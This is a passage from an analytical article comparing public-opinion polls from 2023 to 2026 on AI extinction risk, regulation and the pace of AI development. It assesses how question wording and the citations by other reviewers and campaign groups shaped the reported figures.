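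POLITICO also reports a question that made people choose between prioritizing safety and regulation, even if China then developed AI faster, and prioritizing beating China, even if that meant fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identified with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement split 42% to 42%. Of his other voters, 54% chose safety. Each group may have had only a few hundred respondents. With 350 in each, the margin of error on the 12-point difference in the share choosing safety would be about 7 points, so the two groups probably differed, though perhaps not by much.

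This puts the White House at odds with many of its own voters, since it has pushed for light regulation, partly on the grounds that America must beat China. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters were mostly not persuaded that no regulation was best. He also thought Americans "don't actually want to shut the whole thing down", which fits the low support for a research ban in 2023.

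The POLITICO Poll returned to the subject in September 2026. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but does not name the pollster. The wording could explain most of the difference between this figure and the 26% who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 or more in 2023. A "real possibility" could be a much smaller chance than 1 in 10, and in 2023, 64% of Americans with an opinion put the odds at 1 in 1,000 or higher. Respondents to the 2026 poll were still split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce the danger, and Trump voters were especially likely to put keeping the lead first.

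## How do the results compare with other polls, and who has used them?

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In 2023, 26% of Americans told Public First that the odds of extinction were 1 in 10 or more. People have probably become more worried since then, but we can't tell by how much from these two polls, because Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were and Public First asked how likely they thought extinction was.

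### Extinction

Other pollsters have asked about human extinction in several ways. Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) asked people in Britain to rate it as likely or unlikely. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. A 2026 YouGov poll for The Economist asked whether people agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die.

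The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American group that campaigns on AI policy, polled voters with YouGov in 2023. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) report the result in a review of AI polling for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their review, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, shares its title with a Public First report.

| Date | Pollster | Sample | Question about AI | Result |
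|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Public First | 2,003 UK and 2,052 US adults | Odds that it causes extinction within a hundred years | 1 in 10 or more: 21% (UK), 26% (US) |
| July 2023 | AIPI | About 1,000 US registered voters | Concern that it causes extinction | Very or extremely concerned: 50% |
| September 2023 | Ipsos | 5,098 UK adults aged 16 or over | Likelihood that it leads to extinction | Likely: 19%; unlikely: 54% |
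| August 2025 | YouGov | 1,128 US adult citizens | Up to three most likely causes of extinction | Robots or AI: 16% |
| May–June 2026 | YouGov | US adults | Everyone dies if anybody builds superintelligence | Agree: 22%; disagree: 50% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very: 38%; somewhat: 35% |

All of these figures can be right, because the same person could sound alarmed in one poll and calm in another. A woman who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, but thinks nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are more dangerous, would count towards Public First's headline figure. She would also tell Ipsos that extinction was unlikely, not pick AI from YouGov's list, reject Yudkowsky's claim, and tell Quinnipiac that she was somewhat concerned. Someone who put the odds of extinction from AI at one in a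 million would still pick AI from YouGov's list if he thought every other threat was even less likely to end humanity.

The British figures from Ipsos (19%) and Public First (21%) are close, but this is partly a coincidence, because the polls asked different questions. Ipsos used the word "likely", which usually means more than an even chance. Public First asked for odds, and in its American survey only 14% put them at 1 in 2 or higher. Ipsos also set no time limit, so its respondents could count a disaster many centuries away. Ipsos has the better sample, because it recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses and gives tablets to offline households. Only 9% of its respondents said they did not know, compared with about 22% in Public First's British survey. Words are probably easier to choose between than odds, and Ipsos also offered "neither likely nor unlikely", which 18% chose.

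Many people in YouGov's poll had room to pick AI but left it out. They could choose up to three dangers, and the published percentages add up to only about 2.3 choices for each person who gave an answer, so at least a third of those people must have left a choice unused. The limit may still have lowered AI's 16%, since 55% picked nuclear war and 34% picked climate change.

The 22% agreement with Yudkowsky is surprisingly high for such an absolute claim. Some of these respondents may tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, since majorities also agreed with most of the other statements about AI in that poll, both hopeful and critical. YouGov's conclusion that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat goes too far. Only half disagreed with Yudkowsky's claim, and a person can reject certain doom while still thinking the risk is serious.

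Quinnipiac's 73% has the opposite problem, because people can be "somewhat concerned" that something could happen without taking the danger seriously. The 38% who were very concerned are a better guide to how many do. 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Dreksler and colleagues warn that polls about AI alone can make it seem a bigger worry than it is. In the few studies that compared it with other global risks, it ranked low.

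Despite their different wordings, the polls found that older people are less worried about extinction. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 21% of adults under 30 chose AI as a likely cause, compared with 11% of those aged 65 or over. Ipsos found that people over 65 were more likely than others to call extinction unlikely, and Public First found a similar gap in its American survey. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the pattern, since three pollsters found it across two countries.

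In YouGov's 2026 poll, 38% of Americans thought AI was already as good as humans at thinking and reasoning, or better. In 2023, 28% told Public First that an AI as smart as a human already existed. Some of the difference probably reflects how much AI has improved since then, but "reasoning" is also a narrower standard than being as smart as a human.

### A new regulator

In March 2023, Public First asked Americans about a new agency like the Food and Drug Administration. Dreksler and colleagues list three other American polls from that year with similar questions.

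| Date | Pollster | Agency | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Monmouth University | Like the FDA | 55% | 41% |
| March 2023 | Public First | Like the FDA | 50% | 23% |
| April 2023 | Elsey and Moss | Like the FDA | 70%, including those leaning towards yes | – |
| July 2023 | AIPI | Federal agency | 56% | 14% |

Support hardly varies, except in the April poll, which counted people only leaning towards yes as supporters. Opposition varies a lot, and so does the share who took neither side: 4% in Monmouth's poll, 27% in Public First's and 30% in AIPI's. This suggests that much of the opposition is weak, and that opponents are more likely than supporters to choose a neutral answer when one is offered. Opinion may also have shifted in those six months, as ChatGPT spread and the argument about AI risk became public, but support would then probably have risen as opposition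 fell, and it barely did.

### Is AI developing too quickly?

In April 2026, 44% of Americans told The POLITICO Poll that AI was developing too quickly. Other pollsters found much higher figures that year. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports one from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

| Fieldwork | Pollster | Sample | Too quickly | About right | Too slowly |
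|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–14 April 2026 | The POLITICO Poll | 2,035 US adults | 44% | – | – |
| 9–11 May 2026 | YouGov | US adults, opt-in panel | 71% | – | 2% |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | YouGov | US adults, opt-in panel | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC | 2,140 US adults, probability panel | 64% | About 25% | 8% |

The 27-point difference is far too large for sampling error, and opinion is unlikely to have moved that much in the 25 days between the POLITICO poll and YouGov's first one. One possible cause is the share of "don't know" answers. Public First's 2023 question about pace drew 16%, while AP-NORC's figures allow for at most about 3%. But if 16% of POLITICO's respondents had also been unsure, leaving them out would raise the 44% only to 52%. The rest of the gap must come mainly from the wording, the other answer options or the make-up of the samples.

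Using volunteers instead of randomly chosen people does not seem to be the main reason. YouGov's panel consists of volunteers and AP-NORC's does not, yet their figures are one point apart. That 64% is probably also the figure in Fortune's headline, in which case the two count as one piece of evidence. YouGov's result fell six points within three weeks on a question it calls similar, so small differences between polls on this subject may mean little.

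The change in party differences is better evidence of a real shift. In 2023, 43% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats told Public First that they wanted slower development. By September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. Different wording can easily raise or lower both parties' figures, but it is less likely to reverse their order. The reversal may be recent, since YouGov found only a small gap in June (71% to 66%).

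The safest way to measure a change in overall concern is to follow one pollster's results on one question. For example, Dreksler and colleagues cite Pew Research Center polls in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Public First's first surveys fell in the middle of that rise, so later polls might have found more worry even with the same questions. Opinion looks steadier in 2026. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

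### Slowing down and the choice of alternatives

Wording matters even more when pollsters ask what should happen next. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list of polls compiled by the American campaign group, reports that 72% of voters in AIPI's 2023 poll preferred to slow AI development down. Four months before that poll, Public First had found that 33% of Americans favoured slower development.

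Public Citizen does not print the question behind the 72%, but leaving out a "same pace" option could produce a gap this large. In Public First's survey, 39% wanted development to continue at the same pace and 33% wanted it slower. That 33% is three-quarters of the 44% who wanted the pace to change. If the survey had offered only "slower" and "faster", about 75% of the same people might have chosen "slower".

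Public Citizen quotes the two options in a later AIPI poll, from July 2024. One was "taking a careful, controlled approach" by holding back tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the US. The other was "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" so that America would be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75% chose the careful approach.

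When Public First offered people in Britain a similar choice that spring, they split 43% to 39%. The two polls were in different countries, but they also attached different consequences to caution. AIPI's question leaned towards caution by presenting it as protection from terrorists, while Public First's leaned against it by presenting it as letting countries like China take the lead.

Few people seem to object to delay by itself. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When asked what the companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. Results have been much closer when questions mention China, including in The POLITICO Poll. This suggests that many people would accept slower progress but are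 less willing to let a rival get ahead.

### Who has used Public First's AI polls?

The Center for Data Innovation, Public First's partner in 2024, used the British results to comment on government policy. In its press release, *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs*, Bhatti urged government and industry to pay close attention to public opinion if Britain was to remain a leader in AI. She argued that people supported responsible development but that about as many wanted the country to stay at the frontier, which is a fair reading of such a close result.

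The headline is also accurate, since 39% of respondents expected AI to make society better and 31% expected it to make society worse. But the positive finding comes first, and Bhatti reports further down that worry, anxiety and fear had all increased since 2023. ITIF, the parent of her organisation, published the same release in July 2024.

Dreksler and colleagues used both of the 2023 reports, mostly for what people thought about jobs and how they ranked AI among other dangers. Not all of the figures kept their original meaning:

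| Used by | Figure | Were the wording and base kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatti | 76% want labels on AI content immediately | Yes |
| Bhatti | 43% for responsibility, 39% for speed | Partly: China is missing |
| Bhatti | More people oppose a research ban than support it | Partly: the answer "later" is missing |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 20% (UK) and 28% (US) see a real risk that AI causes a breakdown of civilisation | Yes |
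| Dreksler and colleagues | 49% (UK) and 44% (US) choose unemployment as a top risk | Partly: the limit of three choices is missing |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 40% (UK) and 45% (US) think AI could do their job better within a decade | Unclear: given as a share of all adults, but probably of people with a job |

Leaving out China makes the 43% look less committed than they were, because those people had accepted that a rival might take the lead. Leaving out "later" matters more, because many people who did not want a research ban now were open to one in future. A reader of the release would therefore think opposition to a ban was firmer than it was. Bhatti also reports that 21% thought creating a superintelligence was a good idea, but not that 51% thought it was a bad one. The release gives no figure for the risk of extinction.

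One passage in the review by Dreksler and colleagues describes unemployment as the answer people gave when asked for "the greatest risk". This suggests that 49% of British adults put it first, but they could choose three risks and did not rank them. The review also classes Public First as a think tank or civil society organisation, although it is a consultancy with commercial clients.

Their chapters on risk and regulation leave out Public First's two most relevant results, the odds respondents gave of extinction and their support for a regulator. Leaving out the second is strange, because they cite polls by Monmouth and by Elsey and Moss on the same kind of agency.

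The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) does not cite Public First. The institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, wrote this review for policymakers just before the UK's AI Safety Summit. The review drew on 14 representative surveys but concentrated on uses of AI that already affect people, such as facial recognition and welfare decisions, so questions about superintelligence may have seemed irrelevant. The institute also argues that surveys record immediate reactions but explain them poorly, and that complex subjects need longer discussions in which people first hear from experts. This criticism applies to Public First's questions on superintelligence, since many respondents hadn't known that anyone was trying to build it.

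Public Citizen lists dozens of polls to argue that voters "overwhelmingly" oppose the development of AI. It credits none of them to Public First, whose more divided results would not have helped the group's case.
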